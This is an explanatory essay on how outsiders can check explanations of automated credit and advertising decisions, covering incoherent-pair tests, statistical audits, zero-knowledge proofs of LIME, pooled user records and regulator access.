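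They divide a model's features into two groups. Discriminatory features are those that the provider doesn't want to mention. The law may forbid their use, or the provider may want to hide them from competitors, the press or users who would manipulate them. All other features are legitimate. A classifier is legitimate if its decision never changes when only the discriminatory features change.

An explanation here means a rule of the form "whenever a is true, the decision is b" that always holds. For example, a bouncer might say, "We refuse anyone in white shoes." If the bouncer really applied this rule to everyone, it would clear them of discrimination, because the rule mentions only shoes and is enough by itself to produce the refusal.

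A guest turned away for wearing white shoes can check that she is wearing them and that the reason is consistent with being refused. CK could have used the second check to fault Dun & Bradstreet's explanation, because a very good credit standing does not explain a refusal. But a guest alone at the door can't check whether the bouncer also refuses other people in white shoes.

The proof that one explanation can't reveal a lie works by counting possible classifiers. Suppose a loan form has three legitimate yes-or-no features: a steady job, existing debts and a missed payment. These give eight possible combinations of answers. A legitimate classifier accepts or refuses each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 such classifiers. Each has an opposite that reverses every decision. Exactly one classifier in each pair refuses our applicant, so 128 of the 256 do.

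The same argument works for any number of legitimate features. Exactly half of all legitimate classifiers agree with any given decision, including one the bank made because of the applicant's sex. An honest bank using one of those classifiers could have sent her the same refusal, with the same explanation, which concerned her, fitted the decision and mentioned nothing discriminatory. She therefore cannot tell from what she receives whether her bank is honest.

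The proof requires only one such classifier, and there are 128. Many of them would make little sense as lending policies, for example because they refuse people with steady jobs and accept everyone else. Le Merrer and Trédan accept that a false explanation might make no sense to the user, which could give her another way to detect it, but a dishonest bank needs to find only one plausible explanation.

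They describe their result as a formal proof of why people cannot trust Facebook's explanations of advertisements. It proves that a user couldn't detect a lie from one explanation. The evidence on whether Facebook's explanations were actually reliable comes instead from the campaigns that Andreou and colleagues paid for.

### Incoherent pairs

Le Merrer and Trédan imagine a club that admits people in disguise only if they are under 60. The bouncer turns away a 62-year-old in disguise but admits a 49-year-old dressed the same way. Comparing the two guests can expose the bouncer. They form an incoherent pair, meaning two inputs with the same legitimate features but different decisions.

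An incoherent pair proves that the classifier relies on a discriminatory feature. A classifier that used only legitimate features would receive identical information about both guests, so it would treat them alike. This proof uses only the decisions, so it works whether or not the club explains them. If the club has also told the older guest that it never admits people in disguise, the pair proves that explanation false.

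A classifier relies on a discriminatory feature if changing that feature changes the decision for at least one input. The inputs before and after the change form an incoherent pair, so every such classifier has at least one. Someone who tested every possible input would therefore find any discrimination.

But a classifier may have only one such pair. A form with 20 legitimate yes-or-no features and one for the applicant's sex has 1,048,576 combinations of legitimate features, and a model could treat men and women differently in just one of them. To rule that out by querying, an outsider would have to send all 2,097,152 possible forms, because leaving one out would leave her unsure about the pair it belonged to. The bank's engineer would need just as many queries, but she could instead inspect the model to see whether it receives the applicant's sex.

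Collecting the decisions that customers happen to receive would take even longer, because many customers would submit forms already in the collection. If all forms were equally likely, it would take about 30 million decisions to see every one.

A real pair is conclusive only if the two people match on every legitimate feature that the model uses. If a bank also uses credit bureau data, two applicants with identical forms might have different payment histories, which could legitimately explain the different decisions. The argument also holds only if the model always gives the same decision for the same input.

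Le Merrer and Trédan's detection method is better suited to loans than to Facebook's advertisements. A loan applicant, like a guest at a club, is either accepted or refused, so one rule can't correctly justify both outcomes. A recommendation system can show a user one item without rejecting another, and Le Merrer and Trédan note that such outputs don't contradict each other in the same way.

### A test on credit data

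To find out how rare incoherent pairs are in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan used the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each as a good or bad credit risk. They trained 30 small neural networks on it, with an average accuracy of about 77% on validation data. They treated four features as discriminatory: employment, age, being a foreigner, and a single feature that combines sex and family status. They included these features among the inputs but did not design the networks to discriminate.

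They set aside 50 customers as test profiles. They replaced each customer's discriminatory features with those of the other 49 in turn and kept the legitimate features unchanged, which produced 2,450 altered profiles. An altered profile and its original formed an incoherent pair if a network labelled them differently.

On average, swapping one feature changed between 0.27% and 2.27% of the decisions, and swapping all four changed 4.25%. From these rates, the researchers calculated how many pairs a user would have to test before she could be 99% confident that a network like these would have been caught. If a fraction p of pairs is incoherent, n independent pairs all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.01 gives

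n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 4.25%, the formula gives 107 pairs, but the paper gives 160. Its other four numbers are also higher than the formula allows:

| Features swapped | Decisions changed | Pairs in the paper, for 99% confidence | Formula, 99% confidence | Formula, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and family status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 | 2,555 |
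| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 | 490 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 | 160 |

The paper's five numbers match the last column, which is for 99.9% confidence, except that those for employment and age have changed places. The researchers probably used 0.001 where they meant 0.01. The 2020 journal version repeats the preprint's numbers and still defines 99% confidence as a chance of error below 1%. Le Merrer's *The bouncer problem (code for experiments)* describes how the program measures the swap rates but not how the number of pairs was calculated, so it doesn't show whether this mistake occurred.

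With the corrected numbers, the test takes about a third fewer queries in most cases and half as many for employment. These are numbers of pairs, and one original profile can belong to many pairs. If a user compared each original with up to 49 altered versions, she could test 107 pairs with 110 queries. She would often need fewer pairs to catch a discriminating network, since if 4.25% of pairs are incoherent, she would find the first one after 24 pairs on average.

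The formula is too optimistic because it applies the average rate to every network. The rate for all four features had a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points across the networks, so some networks must have been much harder to catch than others. If half of them had a rate of 1% and half a rate of 7.5%, the average would be the same and the spread similar, but after 107 pairs a user would still miss 17% of the networks, nearly all of them from the low-rate group. She would need about 390 pairs to miss only 1%.

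In another respect, the experiment makes detection look harder than it has to be. Swapping values between two customers who are both foreigners, or both not, leaves the profile unchanged, so it can't reveal anything. If 96% of the customers had the same value for this feature, only about 8% of swaps would alter the profile. A rate of 2.27% over all swaps would then mean that nearly 30% of the swaps that altered the profile affected the decision. A user who always chose the opposite value would need about 13 pairs instead of 201.

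In their other experiment, Le Merrer and Trédan picked one of the four features at random and gave it any value in its range, such as an age between 18 and 100. This changed 8.09% of the decisions, compared with an average of 1.45% for the four single-feature swaps. At that rate, 55 pairs are enough for 99% confidence. However, some of the profiles look artificial, so a provider might recognise them as tests.

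The rates for individual features need to be interpreted with some caution. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit*, a corrected version of the data, the widely used original has severe errors in its coding information. The networks' decisions did change as reported, but a value labelled "foreigner" may not mean that the applicant was a foreigner.

### How much discrimination would a test catch?

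The German Credit networks relied only slightly on the four features. Stronger discrimination produces more incoherent pairs and is easier to find. Le Merrer and Trédan relate this to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb that a procedure may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's.

Suppose that discrimination only ever harms one group, so that anyone in it whom the bank approves would also have been approved as a member of the other group. The share of incoherent pairs is then

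P(pair) = s · (1 − α)

where s is the success rate of the favoured group and α is the other group's rate divided by s. Both rates here refer to people with the same legitimate features. If a bank approves 60% of men and 48% of otherwise identical women, α is 0.8 and 12% of the pairs are incoherent. A user could detect this with 99% confidence by testing 37 pairs.

Discrimination is harder to find when the bank refuses nearly everyone, because most pairs then consist of two refusals. With approval rates of 5% and 4%, α is still 0.8, but only 1% of pairs are incoherent, and the user would need 459 pairs.

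These numbers are far smaller than an exhaustive search would require. Even if each of the 24 features in the German Credit data had only two possible values, there would be about 16.8 million possible profiles. The paper's largest requirement is 2,555 pairs, which is also smaller than the 5,000 queries that LIME sends by default for one table row. Le Merrer and Trédan acknowledge that their experiment is far from the worst case, and they add in the journal version that there may be more efficient ways to search.

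They nevertheless conclude that an isolated user could hardly detect the deception in practice, and that this undermines remote explainability in general. The first conclusion is right for the loan applicant, who can submit only one form. It is too pessimistic for a customer who can buy thousands of decisions, and perhaps for a regulator, unless the provider blocks them for sending too many queries.

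### When the provider is honest, or uses LIME

The proof assumes the provider is willing to lie. A bank that runs LIME carefully on its own model, with as many queries as it needs and the real training data, can give the applicant a better explanation than any outsider could. The bouncer problem shows that the applicant can't tell this bank from a dishonest one by reading the explanation she receives, but it gives no estimate of how many providers are dishonest.

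It also assumes that explanations are exact rules, which LIME's weights are not. Suppose the bank reports that a low income reduced her estimated chance of repayment by 0.2. If she then meets a customer with an equally low income who got a loan, that doesn't prove the bank lied, because other features may have outweighed income in his case. Two conflicting LIME explanations of the same decision wouldn't prove dishonesty either, since honest runs can differ when they draw different perturbations. Even an anchor, which has the form of a rule, allows some exceptions.

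This leaves a provider more freedom than exact rules would. An explanation limited to five features may omit the sixth, and the choice of kernel width can change the sign of a weight. A bank with unlimited queries could run LIME with many settings and send the applicant the result it found least embarrassing, and every number in it would still be a genuine output of LIME. Incoherent pairs are still useful here because they depend only on the bank's decisions, so the bank can't hide them by changing LIME's settings.

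However, users can't look for such pairs unless they know which features to change and which to hold constant. In the German Credit test, the researchers knew all 24 features and had chosen the four suspicious ones. Outsiders rarely have a full list of features. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a count of up to 893 features for placing advertisements on Facebook, and they expect that providers won't want to publish complete lists.

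A model can also discriminate without producing any incoherent pairs. If a bank's model does not use ethnic origin but rejects everyone from a district where most residents belong to one minority, two applicants who differ only in origin will always get the same decision. Le Merrer and Trédan deliberately leave such substitute features out of their analysis. A user who suspects that district is a substitute for origin would have to treat it as a discriminatory feature too and test pairs of applicants from different districts.

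If the list of scores that the expert in Vienna proposed included each person's features, CK could use it to look for incoherent pairs without sending any queries. She could search it for someone who matched her in every legitimate respect but had a different score. With many features, though, an exact match among real customers may not exist.

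## How can an outsider check a supplied explanation?

Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a refused loan applicant can't tell from one explanation whether the bank is honest. They hoped this result would encourage work on two ways to check explanations, cryptographic proofs and systems in which users pool what they observe. Statistical audits are another way, and other researchers have worked out how many decisions such an audit needs. Regulators can also demand access that customers don't have.

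| Way of checking | What the outsider needs | What she then knows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical audit | Decisions and explanations for many randomly chosen people | Roughly how many explanations misdescribe the model | Possibly billions of decisions |
| Cryptographic proof | A public commitment to the model, and a proof with each explanation | That the provider ran the agreed method on that model | Minutes of the provider's computing time per explanation |
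| Pooled observation | Records from many users | Contradictions and average patterns among those users | Recruiting users and protecting their privacy |
| Privileged access | More queries, internal data or the model itself | As much as the access allows | Legal powers and expert staff |

### Testing an explanation on other people

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor, such as a regulator or a group of customers, who receives the inputs, decisions and explanations for n people drawn at random from everyone the model judges. The auditor can't choose the people or look inside the model.

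An explanation in this framework consists of a region around the person, R_x, and a simple classifier, g_x, which should match the model f for everyone in the region. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refuses people who earn less than 20,000 and missed a payment last year. The region contains everybody who fits that description, and g_x always answers "refuse". If the auditor finds 50 other people in the region and the bank lent to five of them, she estimates the explanation's error at 10%. The exact error is

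L(x) = P( g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R_x )

where x′ is another person drawn at random.

The bank's explanation has the form of an anchor. LIME also produces a simple classifier, its surrogate, but LIME sets no sharp boundary between points near the input and points far from it, so the provider would also have to state a region. The results don't cover SHAP, because it is unclear what region or classifier a list of Shapley values stands for.

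The auditor chooses a threshold, γ, and estimates the share of people whose explanations have an error of at least γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this share to the average error, which can be the same for many mediocre explanations as for a few terrible ones.

To estimate the share of people in a region for whom an explanation is wrong, the auditor needs to test several people from that region. Suppose each of lender A's explanations is wrong for 10% of the people in its region, while half of lender B's explanations are perfect and the other half are wrong for 20%. If an explanation passes when it is wrong for at most 15% of people, all of A's pass and half of B's fail. But with only one test person per region, the auditor finds a contradiction in 10% of the regions at either lender. With two test people per region, both contradict the explanation in 1% of A's regions and 2% of B's,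 so she can begin to tell the lenders apart.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg extend this idea to prove that audits need a lot of data. They construct two families of models that an auditor cannot tell apart even when she has many people in each region. At the strict tolerances used below, she learns nothing about which family the model comes from until at least 24 of her people fall into the same region.

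### How many decisions does an audit need?

The answer depends mainly on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. It also depends on two tolerances, ε₁ and ε₂. The auditor may misjudge explanations whose error is within a fraction ε₁ of the threshold, and her final estimate may be off by up to ε₂.

For every auditing method, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove, there is some model with some set of explanations on which the method fails at least a third of the time if

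n ≤ 1 / (2592 · ε · λ^(1 − 8ε))

where ε is the larger tolerance. The proof requires both tolerances to be below 1/48 and λ to be below ε₂².

They also describe a method that works with enough data. The auditor sets some people aside, tests their explanations on everyone else, and skips any region that contains fewer than k test people. The method succeeds with probability 1 − δ if

n ≥ (61/ε₂²) · ln(12/δ) + (k/λ) · ln(88k/(ε₂δ))

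k = ln(176/(ε₂δ)) / (2γ²ε₁²)

Suppose the threshold is 10% and the auditor wants 95% confidence. In a strict audit, both tolerances are 0.01, so she has to distinguish an error of 9.9% from one of 10.1% and estimate the share of bad explanations to within one percentage point. In a loose audit, with ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = 0.1, she only has to distinguish 5% from 15% and estimate the share to within ten points. The formulas give these numbers of decisions:

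| People in the smallest region | Strict audit can fail up to | Strict audit succeeds from | Loose audit succeeds from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | (formula does not apply) | 1.8 billion | 400,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,500 | 18 trillion | 3.6 billion |
| 1 in 94 billion | 480 million | 1.7 × 10^19 | 3.4 × 10^15 |

In the middle row, the two figures for the strict audit differ by a factor of more than ten billion, so the theory barely narrows down how many decisions she needs. It is more certain that the number rises almost in proportion to 1/λ. The lower figure also describes the worst case, so an ordinary credit model could be easier to audit than the models in the proof. The loose audit, which is probably closer to what a regulator would want, has no proven minimum.

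Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call passing such an audit a necessary condition for trusting an explanation. It isn't sufficient, they point out, because an explanation can match the model closely and still mislead in some other way.

### Small regions in many dimensions

Regions shrink quickly as they depend on more features. Suppose a region includes only people who resemble the applicant on every feature, half the population resembles her on any one feature, and the features are independent. The region then contains one person in 1,024 with 10 features, and about one in 16.8 million with 24. An anchor avoids this by leaving most features unrestricted. A rule with three conditions, each true of half the population, covers one person in eight however many other features there are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that outsiders can audit anchors for tabular data with few columns.

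For linear explanations, they prove a more extreme result. They place the data on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so it can follow the model's curved boundary only over a small patch. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that covers a ball around the point therefore either has an error of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 24 features, that is at most one person in 94 billion, as in the last row of the table. The strict audit could then fail even with 480 million decisions.

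The example is highly artificial, because no lender's data lie on spheres and, with 24 features, the outer sphere is larger than the middle one by only about one part in two million. For image explanations, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg infer that the regions are tiny because published explanations look so specific, but they don't measure the regions. It is therefore unclear how small the regions would be for a real credit model.

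*Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports the negative result with a different method, which applies directly to anchors. It represents the explanations as a network of points and links those close enough to be informative about each other. An audit needs a lot of data if the network contains a large set of points with no links among them, as happens when the regions are very small.

### Proving that the provider ran LIME correctly

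Statistical audits leave the checking to the outsider. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, call this lopsided and infeasible for individual customers. Their system, also called ExpProof, requires the provider to prove that it computed each explanation correctly.

The method uses two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a short string that the bank computes from the model's weights and publishes. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, and the bank can't later find different weights that match it.

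The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, someone who has found a small figure in a crowded puzzle-book picture can prove it by covering the page with a sheet of card, much larger than the page, that has a small hole over the figure. The viewer sees the figure but doesn't learn where on the page it is. In ExpProof, the secret is the model's weights, and the statement is that running LIME on the committed model produces the given decision and explanation.

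The bank first commits to its weights and to a random number. The model's architecture is public, and the LIME settings are either public or part of the commitment. Each applicant then sends a random number of her own when she applies. The sum of the two numbers determines the perturbations, so the bank can't keep rerunning LIME until it gets a sample it likes. The proof covers the choice of perturbations, the model's output for each one, and the fit.

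Proving a calculation this way takes much more computing than doing it, so Yadav and colleagues have the bank fit LIME's surrogate in the ordinary way, outside the proof. The bank then proves that no other weights for the surrogate could improve the fit by more than a small tolerance.

They tested ExpProof on three standard datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, which makes about 700 weights at most, and the random forests had five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 perturbations and listed five features. The researchers also tested BorderLIME, a variant that moves away from the applicant in random directions until the model's decision changes, and then explains the nearest point where it did. These are the results for the version of each method that they considered most practical:

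| Model and method | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.25 KB |

The applicant can check the proof in a fraction of a second, without sending extra queries. A bank that refused 10,000 people a year would need about eight days of server time to prove its LIME explanations if it used the neural network, or two weeks if it used the random forest.

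That is practical, but the models tested are tiny and the times are for 300 perturbations. LIME's default for tabular data is 5,000, and using 300 makes its sampling error about four times as large. The bank would also have to round its model's weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1% in the tests.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the bank followed the procedure, but the explanation may still be unfaithful to the model. For example, ExpProof would certify the zero weights that LIME can give to "invoice" and "urgent" in the filter described earlier.

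Yadav and colleagues measured fidelity separately, as the share of 1,000 nearby points to which the surrogate and the model gave the same label. BorderLIME's fidelity was at least as high as LIME's. But if the model refuses everyone near the applicant, a surrogate that always predicts "refuse" has 100% fidelity. BorderLIME avoids such uninformative explanations by explaining a point where the decision changes, although that point represents an invented applicant, not the real one.

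The commitment must also cover the model the bank actually uses. The proof ties the explanation to the decision the committed model returned, but a loan officer could still overrule that decision. If the bank gave different customers different commitments, each customer's proof would still pass, so customers need one public place to compare commitments. They also need to see every input, because an applicant can't check a proof about her application if it includes credit bureau data the bank won't show her.

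A commitment also does not prevent the bank from choosing a deceptive model in the first place. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions and still produce harmless explanations. Preventing this would require a further proof about how the bank trained the model.

Even a faithful explanation may reveal little about the model as a whole. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that the outsider still considers possible. They prove that counterfactuals aren't informative if the model could be any differentiable function, roughly one without jumps or sharp corners. SHAP and anchors aren't informative if it could be any decision tree. An outsider therefore needs some prior knowledge of the model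 to learn much about it from these explanations. The result matters less to a loan applicant who has a verified counterfactual and only wants to know one change that would get her the loan.

Instead of explaining a decision, the provider could prove that the model has a particular property. For someone who suspects sex discrimination, a proof that changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision would be more useful than a certified list of five weights. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier systems that use zero-knowledge proofs to verify the fairness or accuracy of confidential models.

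A newer approach hides the auditor's questions from the provider. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) combines a commitment with private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry. Because the provider doesn't know which entry the auditor is reading, it can't prepare a special answer for her.

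### Pooling observations

Uber raises fares at busy times, which it calls surge pricing. It published no data on supply or demand, so customers had to trust its explanation of the prices. In an early outside study, *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) observed surge pricing from many places at once.

Researchers studying Uber's surge pricing created 43 accounts and wrote a script that contacted the company's servers every five seconds, as an ordinary account would, according to *Uber surge price research says walk a few blocks* (WGBH, 2015). *Uber's Surge Pricing May Not Lead to a Surge in Drivers* (Pacific Standard) reports that they virtually hailed cars for four weeks from fixed points in San Francisco and Manhattan. If all 43 accounts ran without a break, they sent about 21 million queries.

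Uber had said that higher prices help passengers by bringing more drivers onto the road. The researchers found that many drivers instead left the areas where prices had risen, and that passengers could benefit from waiting or walking a few blocks. This tested only Uber's general account of its pricing, since the company gave no explanation of individual fares that the researchers could check.

Chen and colleagues controlled all 43 accounts, so they could place their observers where they wanted. Uber's terms of service prevented them from publishing the data, but they offered part of it to researchers at well-known institutions who would agree not to share it further. These restrictions make the findings harder for others to check.

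More recent audits use the records of real users. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing over time, relies on the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives drivers access to their own data (Article 15) and entitles them to some of it in machine-readable form (Article 20). These records can include information that outsiders never see, such as how the company classifies a driver, and the researchers don't need Uber's consent. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that lets rideshare drivers donate their trip and pay records to labour organisers, who used the results to draft transparency legislation.

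Donated records describe past decisions, so using them takes no queries and the provider can't block them with a rate limit. This helps when platforms are raising the price of data access and banning researchers' accounts, as *FairFare* reports. However, recruiting enough real users takes a lot of time and resources, according to *Why am I seeing this* (2024), which uses language models to simulate users instead. Simulated users don't have to be recruited, but they can't donate decisions that a service made about real people. Volunteers are also not a random sample. If drivers who feel underpaid are more likely to donate their records, the average pay in the data will be too low.

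### How much can a group of customers check?

A group of users can sometimes audit explanations if it is satisfied with knowing their average error. Each member's decision tests every explanation whose region she falls into, so the number of tests grows with the square of the group's size. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's conclusion that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations" is therefore too strong in this case.

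Suppose every region contains one person in 100,000. A group of 10,000 randomly sampled people would get about 10,000 × 10,000 / 100,000 = 1,000 tests. If the explanations are wrong 10% of the time on average, the group could estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. It still couldn't tell lender A from lender B, because their average errors are the same, but it could expose a provider that makes up most of its explanations.

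Even this modest goal is impractical when regions are very small. If a region contains one person in 94 billion, the group needs about three million members to get 100 tests. Every member would also have to share their complete inputs, which for a loan include income, debts and missed payments.

### Giving an auditor more access

An auditor who can choose her own queries doesn't have to wait for real people to fall into a region. She can invent test cases inside it. By a standard statistical bound, the number she needs to estimate one explanation's error to within t, with a chance δ of missing by more, is at most

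ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

An auditor who can choose her inputs needs 738 queries for an error within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The number is the same whether the region contains a tenth of the population or a billionth of it, and it is well below LIME's default of 5,000. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's framework therefore requires many queries largely because it doesn't let the auditor choose her inputs.

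An auditor's test cases have to resemble the real people in the region the explanation covers. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that an auditor who doesn't know a platform's data distribution gets a biased estimate of how the platform's model behaves. For example, if the region covers incomes from 20,000 to 30,000 and most real applicants earn close to 30,000, an auditor who spreads her test cases evenly will give the lower incomes too much weight.

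The model's owner could help an auditor check an explanation. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) argues that auditors can reasonably expect the owner to do part of the work, since the owner often needs a certificate to deploy or sell the model. In an interactive proof, the owner tries to convince the auditor of a claim about the model, and the auditor checks it with fewer queries than she would need alone. The most efficient version relies on synthetic data that accurately mimics real data, so it still requires realistic test cases.

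Researchers disagree about how much access an audit requires. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that querying a model isn't enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit and asks when an auditor needs more. Queries work on any kind of model, let the auditor test new cases and carry less risk than handing over the model. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the provider treats the auditor's queries the same way as its customers' queries. Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME and SHAP shows that a service can treat test inputs differently.

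Access to the model itself clearly helps answer the questions in the loan case. An auditor with the bank's model, LIME settings and random seeds can rerun LIME and see whether she gets the explanation the applicant received. She can also check whether the model receives the applicant's sex. She still has to confirm that the bank gave her the model it uses, and a published commitment would make that easier.

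An auditor with access to data may still get unreliable results. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of systems that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage. The auditor compared outcomes between groups, one of the simplest tasks in auditing, using either summary statistics or individual records with or without the model's outputs. When the simulated provider reduced or anonymised the individual records to protect privacy, error rates could rise enough to make the audit unreliable.

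European law gives public authorities the strongest access. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, market surveillance authorities have full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring. They can also get the source code, but only if other tests have proved insufficient and they need it to judge whether the system complies with the law. For banks, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. Since the duties for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, a supervisor may have little reason to use these powers before then.

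Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks. This could help them check an explanation of Facebook's advertisements, but not of a bank's refusal. Neither law gives the refused applicant access to the model, so she depends on an authority to investigate for her.
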